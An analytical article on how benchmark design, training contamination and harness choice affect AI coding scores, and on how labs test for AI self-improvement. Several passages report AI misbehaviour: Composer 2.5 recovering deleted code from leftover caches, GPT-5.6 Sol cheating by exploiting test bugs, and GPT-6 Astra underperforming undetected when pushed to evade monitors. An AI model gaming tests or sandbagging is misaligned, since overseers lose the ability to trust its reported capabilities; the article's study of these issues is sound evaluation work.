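FrontierCode shows how much a benchmark builder's choice of difficulty can change scores without changing which model leads. Its full set has 150 tasks, and two subsets contain the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. The scores below are average quality grades, with zero for work that a maintainer would reject. The last two rows are calculated from the published averages and are approximate, because Cognition reports each model at whichever reasoning setting worked best for it.

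| Set of tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 150 | 51.8% | 37% | 15 points |
| Hardest 100 | 34.3% | 16% | 18 points |
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% | 10 points |
| Middle 50 | about 55% | about 28% | 27 points |
| Easiest 50 | about 87% | about 79% | 8 points |

Claude Opus 4.8 came first on all three published task sets, but its score ranged from 13.4% to 51.8%. It scored 1.4 times as high as Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model, on the full set and 3.5 times as high on the hardest 50 tasks. Tasks of medium difficulty separated the two models most clearly, since both did well on the easy tasks and badly on the hard ones. A builder that wants a clear ranking should therefore look for medium tasks rather than the hardest ones.

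*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) gives further evidence that model rankings can stay much the same when test questions are selected by how models answer them. It describes a test of social bias in AI models that keeps only questions that provoke a sufficiently biased answer. Raising the threshold for bias changed every model's score but almost entirely preserved the ranking. In one version of the check, a question stayed if any of the models exceeded the threshold, so the selection did not single out one model as Phang and colleagues' filter did. The test concerns bias rather than programming, but it has the same selection problem.

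The builder of an in-house evaluation therefore sets its difficulty, either deliberately or through its rules for keeping tasks. The best model solved 58% of CursorBench 4.0, but that doesn't mean it would solve 58% of Cursor's own work, let alone anyone else's. The ranking of the models is more likely to hold on other work, provided that their scores are far enough apart and their strengths are broadly similar.

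The incumbent agent needs separate treatment because its successes or failures affected which tasks were selected. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to later versions and to other models built from the same base. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring difficulty with the model used to select the questions. A company that wants to compare its incumbent with a rival could have both attempt a random sample of new requests, drawn before the outcomes are known.

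## Can training on the builder's own code and sessions inflate the result?

A builder's choice of tasks affects every model tested, but training on the builder's code and sessions can raise the score of just one. Cursor trains the Composer models itself, and it trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models. If one of these models was trained on Cursor's code or its engineers' sessions, it may score higher on CursorBench than an equally capable model that wasn't.

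In July 2026, Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor said the exact impact was unclear.

### Answers and old code in the training data

Training a model on the test's tasks and their answers is the most direct way to inflate its score. The model can then reproduce the accepted change without finding the fault, as some models could on SWE-bench Verified. Training on a copy of the repository made after the engineer's change can have the same effect, because that copy contains the corrected code. A model trained on an older copy, which contains the fault but not the fix, still learns the surrounding files, the names of internal services and how the company usually handles errors, so it has less to look up during the test.

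Cursor has not said how the snapshot's date compares with the dates of the tasks. Engineers did the work behind the tasks at different times, so the snapshot could contain the answers to some tasks and only the background to others.

Familiarity with a codebase can help a model even when the answer wasn't in its training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave two models altered versions of familiar public repositories and asked them questions about the code. The models relied most on repository-specific names. With unfamiliar versions, both needed many more steps to work out how the code fitted together. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which explores more than the other model, largely kept its accuracy with the extra steps. A model that already knows the code may therefore need fewer steps as well as solve more tasks.

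On CursorBench at high effort, Grok 4.5 took 33 steps per task, while Claude Opus 5 took 48 at the same setting and got the same score. The low step count isn't evidence that the snapshot helped, because Grok 4.5 is also efficient on outside coding tests. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reports that it used 1.9 million tokens (word fragments) per task on those tests, compared with 7.2 million for Claude Fable 5.

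Four months before the disclosure, Cursor wrote in its Composer 2 report that CursorBench reflected real work "while completely avoiding train-set contamination". In an article from the same month, Jain claimed only that using internal code "reduces the risk" that models have seen the tasks. Jain's claim proved more accurate, because a builder that trains its own models can accidentally include its private code in the training data.

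Cursor left CursorBench out of the results chart in the launch post and said it was working on a larger update to the test, but it published the score elsewhere. In its table for CursorBench 3.2, Cursor gives Grok 4.5 a score of 66.7% at high effort, with a star and a note that repeats the disclosure. The caption of a chart on Cursor's product page for the model also includes CursorBench among the results. Cursor says it has removed the data for future models, and Grok 4.6 and 4.7 have no star in later tables.

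### How much could the snapshot have helped?

If the snapshot helps with a share *c* of the tasks and raises the solve rate on those tasks by *d*, the whole score rises by *c* · *d*. With made-up values of a quarter for *c* and 20 percentage points for *d*, Grok 4.5 would gain five points. Taking five points off every Grok 4.5 entry in the table would move its best result from seventh place to 16th out of 53, because so many models score between 62% and 67%.

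Results from outside tests give a rough check. The table compares Grok 4.5 with two Claude models, using each model's best CursorBench 3.2 result. The scores for the two Terminal-Bench versions come from Terminal-Bench itself, and those for SWE-Bench Pro come from *Model Drop*, a newsletter article by handyai.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Grok 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench 3.2 | 62.3% | 66.7% | 70.5% |
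| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.9% | 79.3% | 83.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2% | 64.7% | 80.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 21.1% | 17.8% | 33.8% |

On CursorBench, Grok 4.5 scores about halfway between the two Claude models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it is barely ahead of the weaker one, and on the other two outside tests it is behind both. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has only 74 tasks, so chance could explain the gap between Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 there, but on all three outside tests Grok 4.5 does worse relative to the Claude models than it does on CursorBench.

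If Grok 4.5 were only as good as Opus 4.8 on similar tasks from an unfamiliar company, its home advantage on CursorBench would be about four points. The snapshot could account for all, some or none of that advantage. Opus 4.8 may simply do worse in Cursor's harness, which every model uses on CursorBench. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, the Claude models used Anthropic's own harness, while Grok 4.5 used Cursor's.

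A comparison with GPT-5.5 has the same problem. Grok 4.5 scored 76 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which combines three outside tests, level with GPT-5.5. On CursorBench 3.2, it beats GPT-5.5's best result by 8.3 points. But on the index, each model ran in its own developer's harness, and OpenAI's models tend to score lower in Cursor's harness.

Results for the models trained after Cursor removed the snapshot are also inconclusive. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives scores for Grok 4.7 and two rivals on CursorBench 4.0 and several outside tests. Grok 4.7 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.6 points on CursorBench, but trails it by 1.7 on DeepSWE and leads by only 0.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This could suggest that some advantage on Cursor's own benchmark remained without the snapshot. But Grok 4.7 is 5.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on CursorBench and one point ahead of it on DeepSWE,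 which suggests the opposite.

Cursor is in a much better position to measure the effect. It could score Grok 4.5 separately on tasks from before and after the snapshot date, and compare the change in its score with the change in other models' scores. If Grok 4.5 lost its lead on the newer tasks, the snapshot would be the likely reason.

### Sessions by the same staff

A builder can remove every test task from its training data and still train on closely related work. Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how people work with code and agents. Cursor does not say in the announcement whether that data included its own employees' sessions.

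If the sessions were used in training, the model would have learned how these engineers word their requests and which services they mention without explanation. Some sessions might also contain hints about particular tasks. For example, if another engineer had later complained to the assistant about the same esbuild fault, that conversation would contain the cause of the bug with the three retries. A search for copies of the test task would miss that conversation because the request and the code would both be different.

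### Practice in the same harness

Cursor's Composer models show how a builder can fit a model to its test without using any test task. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. It trained the model further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely.

The model practised in conditions very close to those of CursorBench. It had the tools of Cursor's harness, connected to a copy of the company's live system. Cursor chose a mix of tasks to match the most common uses of its product, and gave more weight to hard tasks later in training. No request appeared twice, so the model had less chance to memorise particular answers, but it could still learn a general way of working.

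The gains over Kimi K2.5 were largest on Cursor's own test. All the scores below come from Cursor's harness.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench-3 | 36.0% | 61.3% | 25.3 points | 63.9% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 8.6 points | 76.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% | 14.4 points | 66.5% |

Comparing the gains directly is unfair because CursorBench separates all models more widely than the public tests do. A better measure is how much of the distance between Kimi K2.5 and a strong outside model the training covered. With GPT-5.4 as the outside model, Composer 2 covered 91% of the distance on CursorBench and about 75% on each public test, a modest advantage on Cursor's own benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, it covered 114% on CursorBench, 80% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 135% on Terminal-Bench, so the advantage is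 no longer clear. The 135% figure is less reliable because the Terminal-Bench score for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's harness.

Part of Composer 2's gain on the public tests seems to come from skill with Cursor's harness. Moonshot reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's 73.7%. Training may therefore have improved Composer 2's ability to fix these bugs only a little, and its use of Cursor's tools a lot. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 still scores 10.9 points above Moonshot's figure, so the training also improved something besides tool use.

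*CoTrace* (2026) gives a clearer example of how the harness can change the apparent result of training. After learning from recorded examples, a model solved 24.7% of a public set of bug fixes in mini-swe-agent, ten percentage points less than before the training. In the harness developed alongside the model, the same trained model solved 35.0%, and attempts that ended without any code change fell from 155 to 64. Someone who tested the model only in mini-swe-agent would have concluded that the training had harmed it.

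Skills learned in one harness can carry over to others. In *Harness-S* (2026), a model trained to cope with failures in its usual harness still outperformed models trained in other ways in Claude Code and OpenClaw, which it had not trained in. Its scores still depended on the harness. Composer's training probably also teaches it some skills that are useful outside Cursor and some that are not.

### Choosing a model by in-house measures

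A builder's code can influence a model even if it never enters the training data. Before training Composer 2, Cursor compared three open models on three in-house measures. The first was how well each model predicted the files in Cursor's private monorepo, which Cursor used because it expected that no model had been trained on them. The second, also built from the monorepo, tested whether a model could recreate a file after a long series of edits. The third, FreshBench, tested knowledge of facts that earlier Composer models had needed to look up.

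Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 over DeepSeek V3.2, although DeepSeek came first on both measures built from Cursor's monorepo. Kimi had the best FreshBench score, and Cursor cited its strong general performance and its efficiency on Cursor's systems. Because Cursor didn't choose the model that knew its code best, the choice probably did little to inflate Composer 2's score on CursorBench.

Cursor measured how well its model predicted the company's internal code throughout the first stage of training, and the predictions improved steadily. Cursor had good reason to track this, because in an experiment with a smaller Qwen model and three amounts of training, better prediction of code went with higher rewards in the reinforcement learning that followed. But a builder that adjusted its training data to improve this one figure would gradually favour the languages and style of its own code over those of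 other companies.

A developer can also use the test to make such choices. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says that Cursor uses CursorBench "throughout training and evaluation". During training, a developer saves many versions of a model and can keep the one with the best score. Suppose ten saved versions are equally good, and chance moves each measured score by about two points. The highest of the ten scores will then be about three points too high on average.

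Rerunning the chosen version on the same tasks removes only part of this error. It corrects for a lucky run, but only new tasks would show whether the version happens to suit the particular tasks in the test. *TransHarness* (2026) raises the same concern about systems that repeatedly improve a harness and keep whichever version scores best on a fixed set of tasks. The changes may suit recurring features of those tasks, which is hard to distinguish from a general improvement using the scores alone.

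Cursor has not said that it picks versions of Composer by their CursorBench scores. It also reports that performance on both CursorBench and a separate set of held-out tasks rose steadily during reinforcement learning. Picking a version that scored well by luck therefore can't explain most of Composer 2's 25-point gain, though it could account for a few points.

### Leaks during the test

An agent can also find the answer while it works, even if it wasn't trained on the builder's code. In Harvest, agents could see the reverted diff through a tool that displays local changes, although Jha and colleagues do not report that any did. The agents also keep access to Meta's version-control and knowledge tools, because restricting these would break their normal work.

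REAP discards requests that give the diff's number, but the diffs for the remaining tasks are still in Meta's records. An agent might find one by searching for the feature it concerns. Such a leak would favour models that explore widely, so it could change the ranking as well as raise the scores.

Training can make a model better at exploiting leaks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a working codebase and had the model rebuild it. In one task, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, worked out its format and recovered the definition of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor discovered these workarounds with monitoring tools.

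If, before anyone notices, training rewards a model for finding leftover copies of deleted code, the model may also look for them in a test. Some of this skill is useful in ordinary work, since reading a compiled library can be a sensible way to learn how it behaves. But when an engineer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted copy to find, so a score that depends on such copies overstates how well the model will do.

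Builders can look for leaks before they publish a score. Terminal-Bench has agents try to cheat on each new task and grades the results in a separate environment that the agent being tested cannot reach.

### Did Composer lose more when the tasks changed?

Another way to look for contamination is to compare scores across versions of a test. If a model has learned the old tasks, its score should fall more than other models' scores when the builder introduces new ones. CursorBench 4.0 added long tasks such as investigations and managing running jobs, and every model in the tables for both 3.2 and 4.0 scored lower on 4.0. The table compares Composer 2.5 with three models that had similar scores on 3.2, using Cursor's later figures.

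| Model | CursorBench 3.2 | CursorBench 4.0 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% | 28.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna High | 56.8% | 29.4% | 27.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 High | 56.9% | 30.8% | 26.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra High | 54.2% | 30.7% | 23.5 points |

Composer 2.5 fell about three points more than the average of the other three. Scores for the 26 combinations of model and effort setting that appear in both tables fell by 21.0 to 28.9 points. Composer 2.5 had the second-largest fall, after GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, an OpenAI model with no star in Cursor's tables. Three of the OpenAI entries lost a larger share of their earlier scores than Composer 2.5 did.

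The previous update, from version 3.1 to 3.2, gave a similar result. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1. Its score fell by 7.1 points on version 3.2, while that of GPT-5.5 at its highest setting fell by 5.9.

These differences are weak evidence of contamination. Composer 2.5 may just be worse at long tasks, or at the instruction-following and tool-use tasks that version 3.2 introduced. Chance could also explain them. If Composer 2.5 and a rival get different results on 30% of the tasks, and versions 3.2 and 4.0 share no tasks, chance would typically change the difference between the two models' drops in score by nearly eight points with 100 tasks in each version, and by about 3.5 points with 500. Cursor has not published the number of tasks.

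An equal fall would not have ruled out inflation in Composer 2.5's score either. The tasks in version 4.0 also come from Cursor sessions, and the models still work in Cursor's harness. Any advantage from familiarity with the company's code, staff and tools would therefore carry over to the new tasks. Comparing versions can detect only an advantage from familiarity with the old tasks themselves.

The comparison would be most useful for Grok 4.5, because Cursor has confirmed that its own code was in the training data. But Grok 4.5 is missing from the version 4.0 table, both as Cursor published it in October 2026 and as it stood in November, and from the version 4.1 table, which no longer includes Composer 2.5.

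### Other companies' models lead the table

Models from other companies hold the top places on CursorBench. On version 3.2, Anthropic and OpenAI models took the first six places. On version 4.1, Cursor ranks Google's Gemini 4 Neon first with 65.4% and the best Grok model 22nd with 48.6%. A company using its test as an advertisement would be unlikely to publish these results. They also show that any home advantage is small enough for an outside model to overcome.

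They do not rule out a smaller one, since a model in 22nd place can still have a score several points too high. The version 4.1 table also leaves out some strong competitors, OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so Cursor's own models probably rank higher than they would in a complete table. According to the market-research firm IDC (2026), OpenAI decided to end Cursor's direct access to its models on November 12, after SpaceX bought Cursor.

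Composer 2.5 does about as well on outside tests as on Cursor's own. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) reports a score of 62 on the Coding Agent Index, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 66 and GPT-5.5 with 65. The three models ranked in the same order on CursorBench 3.1, but Composer 2.5 was only 1.6 and 1.1 points behind. The index and CursorBench use different scales, so the narrower gaps suggest at most a small advantage on Cursor's own test. Composer 2.5's 62 is not comparable with Grok 4.5's 76, because Artificial Analysis changed one of the index's three tests between the two releases.

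The same index gives some evidence that Composer's training improves more than its CursorBench score. Composer 2.5 scored 14 points higher on the index than Composer 2. Its solve rate rose from 12% to 47% on a set of hard tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, but by only two and three points on the other two tests, which cover command-line work and questions about code.

### When is the gain real skill?

A higher score after training on the builder's own work can reflect a real improvement. Cursor's engineers will keep working in the same codebase, so a model that already knows it may do their next job better. Companies also expect new employees to learn the code, and they don't treat an experienced engineer's familiarity with it as cheating. The builder's manager should count this knowledge in the model's favour.

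If training raises a model's solve rate by *h* points on the builder's tasks and by *t* points on the target population, the builder's test overstates the gain by *h* − *t* points. How much of the gain remains on other work depends on what the model has learned and who will use it.

| What the model has learned | Cursor's own staff | Other users of Cursor | Developers with another harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
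| Answers to old tasks | No useful gain | No useful gain | No useful gain |
| Cursor's codebase | Useful | Little use | Little use |
| Cursor's harness | Useful | Useful | Partly useful |
| General programming skill | Useful | Useful | Useful |

Memorised answers do not help even the builder's staff, who have already made the code changes they describe. Skill with the harness is useful to both Cursor's staff and its customers.

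Research on public code suggests that knowing one codebase can be a real skill. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on artificial tasks from Django, a widely used Python framework. A stronger "teacher" model received a vague instruction about a randomly chosen function, changed the code and described the change. It then tried to reproduce the change from the description alone. Shen and colleagues compared the two versions line by line to decide which attempts to use for training.

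The smaller model matched its teacher on Django tasks after training on 8,000 of these attempts, at a cost of about $1,300. It could not match the teacher when trained on general data from other repositories, even with twice as many examples. The training data contained nothing about the test issues or their solutions, so the model had not memorised the answers. Shen and colleagues argue that a model with a codebase stored in its weights can beat one that has to read the code during each task.

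*SWE-smith* (2025) reports a similar gain for SymPy, a mathematics library. A model trained on 700 examples from SymPy alone solved 21.2% of 22 SymPy tasks, compared with 13.6% for one trained on 700 examples from 100 repositories. A larger model that already had general training rose from 33.3% to 42.4% after extra practice on SymPy. Each gain is about two tasks out of 22, so both are uncertain. The specialised models did slightly worse on other repositories. A builder who measured a gain like this on its own code would overstate the model's benefit to outsiders by almost the whole gain.

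Training on a test's own repositories does not always help. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) compared three sets of 500 examples for training a model to find the right function in a codebase. One set came from seven large repositories, another from 500 different ones, and the third from the 12 repositories used in SWE-bench. The set from 500 repositories gave better results than the one from seven, and using SWE-bench's repositories brought no improvement.

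The amount and kind of practice could explain the difference. Shen and colleagues used 16 times as many examples, and their model practised changing code rather than only finding it. None of these experiments reproduces the training of Grok 4.5, whose vast training set included a copy of the code. They make it plausible that the model gained real skill, but they don't show how much.

Training on repository work can also improve or harm a model's other skills, depending on how the training data is formatted. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026), a model's score on HumanEval, a test of short, self-contained programs, fell from 54.1% to 47.6% after training on ordinary diffs. When the training data instead showed each piece of old code with its replacement, and the old code had been checked against the file, the score rose to 59.8%. An outsider who sees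 only a gain on the builder's test cannot know whether the model's other skills improved or declined.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) takes models trained to resolve issues like those in SWE-bench and tests them on other Django tasks, such as completing or repairing code. A real improvement in programming skill should carry over to these tasks. Cursor could similarly estimate *t* by comparing Composer with its base model on private code from other companies.

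Cursor's decision to remove the snapshot from future training makes its later scores a better guide for outsiders, but it may not be the best choice for Cursor's own engineers. If Shen and colleagues are right, a model trained on the company's code would serve those engineers better. Cursor could keep a separate version for internal use to avoid exposing private code to customers.

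## What do such tests show about AI doing a laboratory's own research?

A model that knows its developer's code can better assist the developer's engineers. At an AI laboratory this also matters for safety, because those engineers help build the next model. If AI does much of that work, the laboratory may improve its models faster than its staff can learn to test and control them.

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models need extra safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also track models' ability to do AI research under their own safety policies. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2-Codex, the High level of self-improvement capability is equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer".

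To judge whether a model has reached High, OpenAI needs to know how well the model does the work of OpenAI's own engineers, so tasks from that work are the right place to start. But the tasks can still misrepresent that work if some parts of it are easier to turn into tests than others.

### Routine changes and costly problems

The December 2025 card describes two evaluations made from OpenAI's own work. For OpenAI PRs, the company takes an employee's pull request and restores the code to its state before that pull request. The agent receives a description of the required changes and edits the files with command-line tools and Python. It succeeds only if its code passes all the hidden tests for that task.

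People write both the prompts and the tests for OpenAI's evaluation, so it can include work that began with a vague request or a conversation in a corridor. Meta gives its agents the engineer's original message and discards messages that are too vague to grade. However, OpenAI's prompts may contain decisions that the original engineer had to make alone.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A has 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of large training runs or product launches. The agent gets the code and the files left over from the experiment, and has one attempt to explain what went wrong. The cause might be a subtle bug, or the only symptom might be a strange measurement during training.

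GPT-5.2-Codex scored the same on OpenAI PRs as GPT-5.2 Thinking, the general model released shortly before it. It did about as well on OpenAI-Proof Q&A as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model. OpenAI also used two tests made from public material. GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 30 machine-learning competitions, but better than both older models at reproducing ten published research papers.

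OpenAI concluded from the four tests that it could rule out a High rating. The tests gave conflicting results about whether the model had improved, but that didn't matter much if all the scores were far below what a good engineer could achieve. The decision also looks right in hindsight, because OpenAI didn't rate any model it released to the public as High until November 2026.

### The tests that replaced them

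OpenAI changed most of this set when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It said that models were nearing the maximum score on Monorepo-Bench, and that a review of OPQA had found some problems that were impossible to solve under the test's conditions. OPQA is almost certainly OpenAI-Proof Q&A, since OpenAI lists it under that name in the original GPT-5.2 card. Monorepo-Bench may be a later form of OpenAI PRs, judging by its name. Neither OpenAI PRs nor OpenAI-Proof Q&A is in the new set, which OpenAI used again for GPT-6 Astra in September.

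| Test | What the agent does | Source of the tasks | What OpenAI reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal Research Debugging | Finds and fixes bugs that took researchers hours to days | 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments | GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, below the indicative threshold for High |
| KernelGen 1P | Writes fast low-level programs for AI chips | OpenAI's own hardware | GPT-6 Astra performs strongly |
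| NanoGPT | Speeds up the training of a small language model | A small training set-up on one chip | GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test does not cover training at full scale |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improves an existing model within five hours | 12 combinations of open models and public tests | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra beat GPT-5.5, but often fell back on a few strategies |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solves machine-learning problems | 72 problems, including public competitions | Closer to saturation than the original, but more informative |

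Only the debugging test uses a record of what OpenAI's staff did. Of the tests from December 2025, only MLE-bench remains, with newer competitions replacing the ones that had become too easy or uninformative.

The 78.05% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. An indicative threshold is a guide for one test, and OpenAI bases the overall rating on all the evidence. OpenAI says the result suggests the model is better at searching large codebases and finding likely causes of failures, but that research debugging is "not fully solved".

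Ten weeks later, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the company's finding that Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol does not. Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations the company used to assess the High threshold from those it ran for information. Outsiders can therefore see which tests helped decide the rating and so deserve closer scrutiny.

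### The parts of the job that leave no test

A pull request begins after someone has decided what to change. A research engineer also has to choose which experiments to run, notice when a result looks wrong, and stop work on an idea that isn't producing results. OpenAI PRs leaves out these decisions, so an agent could solve every task in it without being able to make any of them.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share *s* of an engineer's time goes to making changes that someone has already described, and that an agent does a share *r* of this work at no cost in human time. The engineer can then finish

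1 / (1 − *s* · *r*)

times as much as before. If *s* is 40% (an invented figure) and the agent succeeds half the time, output rises by 25%. An agent that always succeeds would raise it by 67%. The remaining 60% of the job then sets the pace, and running more copies of the agent doesn't help unless someone supplies more descriptions.

The debugging test covers some of what OpenAI PRs misses. It includes six tasks on auditing alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In these, the agent has to rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment from a real experiment, without being told what to look for. Doing well on them shows some ability to notice a problem, although someone at OpenAI still chose an experiment that contained one.

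The test is also limited to bugs that researchers eventually solved, so it leaves out any that spoiled an experiment without being noticed. Finding those bugs could be among the most valuable things an AI does for a laboratory, but a score on known bugs is only indirect evidence that it can find them.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A had a narrower sample. A problem qualified by delaying a major project, so selection depended on where the problem occurred as well as how hard it was. A moderately difficult bug in a large training run could hold up many people for a day, while a harder one in a side project might not qualify. Staff are also more likely to remember and document a failure that caused a major delay than the many small faults they fix. The test could show whether a model might have prevented some major delays, but not what share of OpenAI's debugging it could do.

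OpenAI has a much broader record of its staff's work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation could be this large because a monitor can look for misbehaviour without the right answer to the task. Measuring research ability usually requires that answer, and experts need time to establish it.

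The 54,000 tasks could still help with the selection problem. OpenAI could sort a random sample of a few hundred by kind and difficulty, then compare them with the 41 bugs. This would show how unusual the bugs are among the tasks that staff give to Codex, but it would leave out work that staff never delegate.

Tests built from past work can also understate what AI adds to research, because that work records how people solved a problem. An agent might try hundreds of small variations that no engineer would have the patience to test. It can get credit for this on NanoGPT, which measures the result. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent saves, and the best human solution saves 72.38%. On a test based on old pull requests, an agent that reaches the same goal by a different route may fail if the hidden tests check for details of the original change.

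### What can the staff tell the laboratory?

A laboratory can ask its researchers about work that doesn't produce a pull request. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, most staff said they could fully hand over only a small part of their work. A model could solve most of the bugs selected for a test while staff still could not fully hand over most of their work.

That survey is too old to describe current models, and even recent estimates of this kind can be wrong, as METR found in its earlier experiment. Researchers may also find it easier to judge whether a model helped with yesterday's task than whether it could replace a colleague for three months. The second judgement is closer to what a threshold like High requires.

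Outside evaluators have also had trouble. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate how long a task the model could complete alone, measured by the time a person would need. According to OpenAI's summary, METR found an unusually high rate of cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment, and did not consider the result a robust measure. METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test results and reports of incidents that OpenAI had shared. Such an outside judgement is valuable, but it depends partly on evidence that the laboratory selected.

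### How much can 20 problems show?

Suppose that a model solves 10 of the 20 problems in a test like OpenAI-Proof Q&A. If the 20 were a random sample of similar problems, the standard error of the score would be

√(0.5 · 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, and a method suited to small samples puts it at roughly 30% to 70%. The model might fail most problems of this kind or solve most of them.

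Whether a 20-problem test is precise enough depends on how far the model is from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is the level of a mid-career engineer, who would solve 60% of the problems. If a model solves 5 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 11% to 47%, so the laboratory can reasonably conclude that it is below the engineer's level. If it solves 10, the interval includes 60%, and the laboratory can't draw that conclusion. A test this small works for models far below the threshold but becomes unreliable as they approach it, when the laboratory most needs an accurate answer.

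The test is also poor at detecting progress. If one model's true solve rate is 10% and its successor's is 20%, the successor would score no higher than the older model about one time in four, assuming each result is independent. GPT-5.2-Codex doing about as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is therefore weak evidence that the two were equally capable. Giving both models the same problems makes the comparison fairer, but for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the newer model would still have to solve six more problems than the older one and fail none that the older one solved.

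Impossible problems make matters worse by lowering every score, which makes ruling out High look safer than it is. OpenAI has not said how many of the 20 problems were impossible. A problem could be impossible if, for example, the original team found the cause by rerunning an experiment and the agent has only the old logs. If four were impossible, a perfect model would score 80%, and a model that solved 10 would score 50% despite solving 62.5% of the solvable ones.

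The debugging test, with 41 bugs, is only slightly more precise. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of them, or 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 88%. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so solving three more would have raised its score to 85%. OpenAI would need about 260 bugs to narrow the interval to five points on either side.

These intervals are valid only if the bugs are a random sample, but OpenAI does not say that it chose them at random. If staff picked bugs that were well documented, for instance, the true solve rate on all research bugs could lie outside the interval.

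### Reaching a threshold too early or too late

Training on the laboratory's code and records can raise a model's score above a threshold. Whether this is an error depends on what the model learned. Suppose a model trained on internal code solves 80% of old bugs and 65% of equally hard bugs that appeared after its training data ends, while an otherwise equally capable model without that training solves 55% of both. The first model leads by 25 points on old bugs. Fifteen of those points come from having seen answers to the bugs or discussions of them, which won't help with future research. The other 10, which it keeps on new bugs, come from knowing how the laboratory's systems work.

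Those 10 points belong in the score if the laboratory wants to know whether the model can speed up its own research. 55% is the better estimate for a government that wants to know what the model could do at another laboratory, and 80% is the wrong figure for either purpose.

A laboratory can check for remembered answers by collecting new bugs after the training data ends. OpenAI did something similar with ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. In one task, the model failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then recalled a different past vulnerability and used that instead. OpenAI suspected that familiarity with old vulnerabilities had inflated the score, so it built another version from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, which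 suggests that contamination can inflate a score even when the improvement is real.

Tasks that are too hard cause the opposite error. Each problem in OpenAI-Proof Q&A had taken a team more than a day, but the threshold for High refers to a single mid-career engineer. A model could match that engineer and still fail most of the problems. It could also go from solving a fifth of ordinary pull requests to solving nearly all of them while its score on the 20 problems stayed close to zero. A laboratory that relied on the harder test would see little change while AI took over much of its routine work.

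Very hard tests can also become easy within a few releases. For another cybersecurity test, OpenAI chose 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them. A laboratory therefore needs tasks at several levels of difficulty if it wants a warning before a model reaches the hardest level.

A model might also score low on purpose. GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Because the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it doesn't show that Astra held back in the debugging test. If it did, better sampling of staff work would not correct the error, since the model could underperform on typical tasks as easily as on unusual ones.

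If a laboratory rates a model High too early, it spends money on safeguards and may delay a useful product. If it does this too late, its staff may already be using the model to build the next one with less monitoring than the policy requires. A cautious laboratory would therefore rule out High only when the top of the interval, not just the score, is below the threshold. The top of the interval for GPT-6 Astra on the debugging test was 88%.

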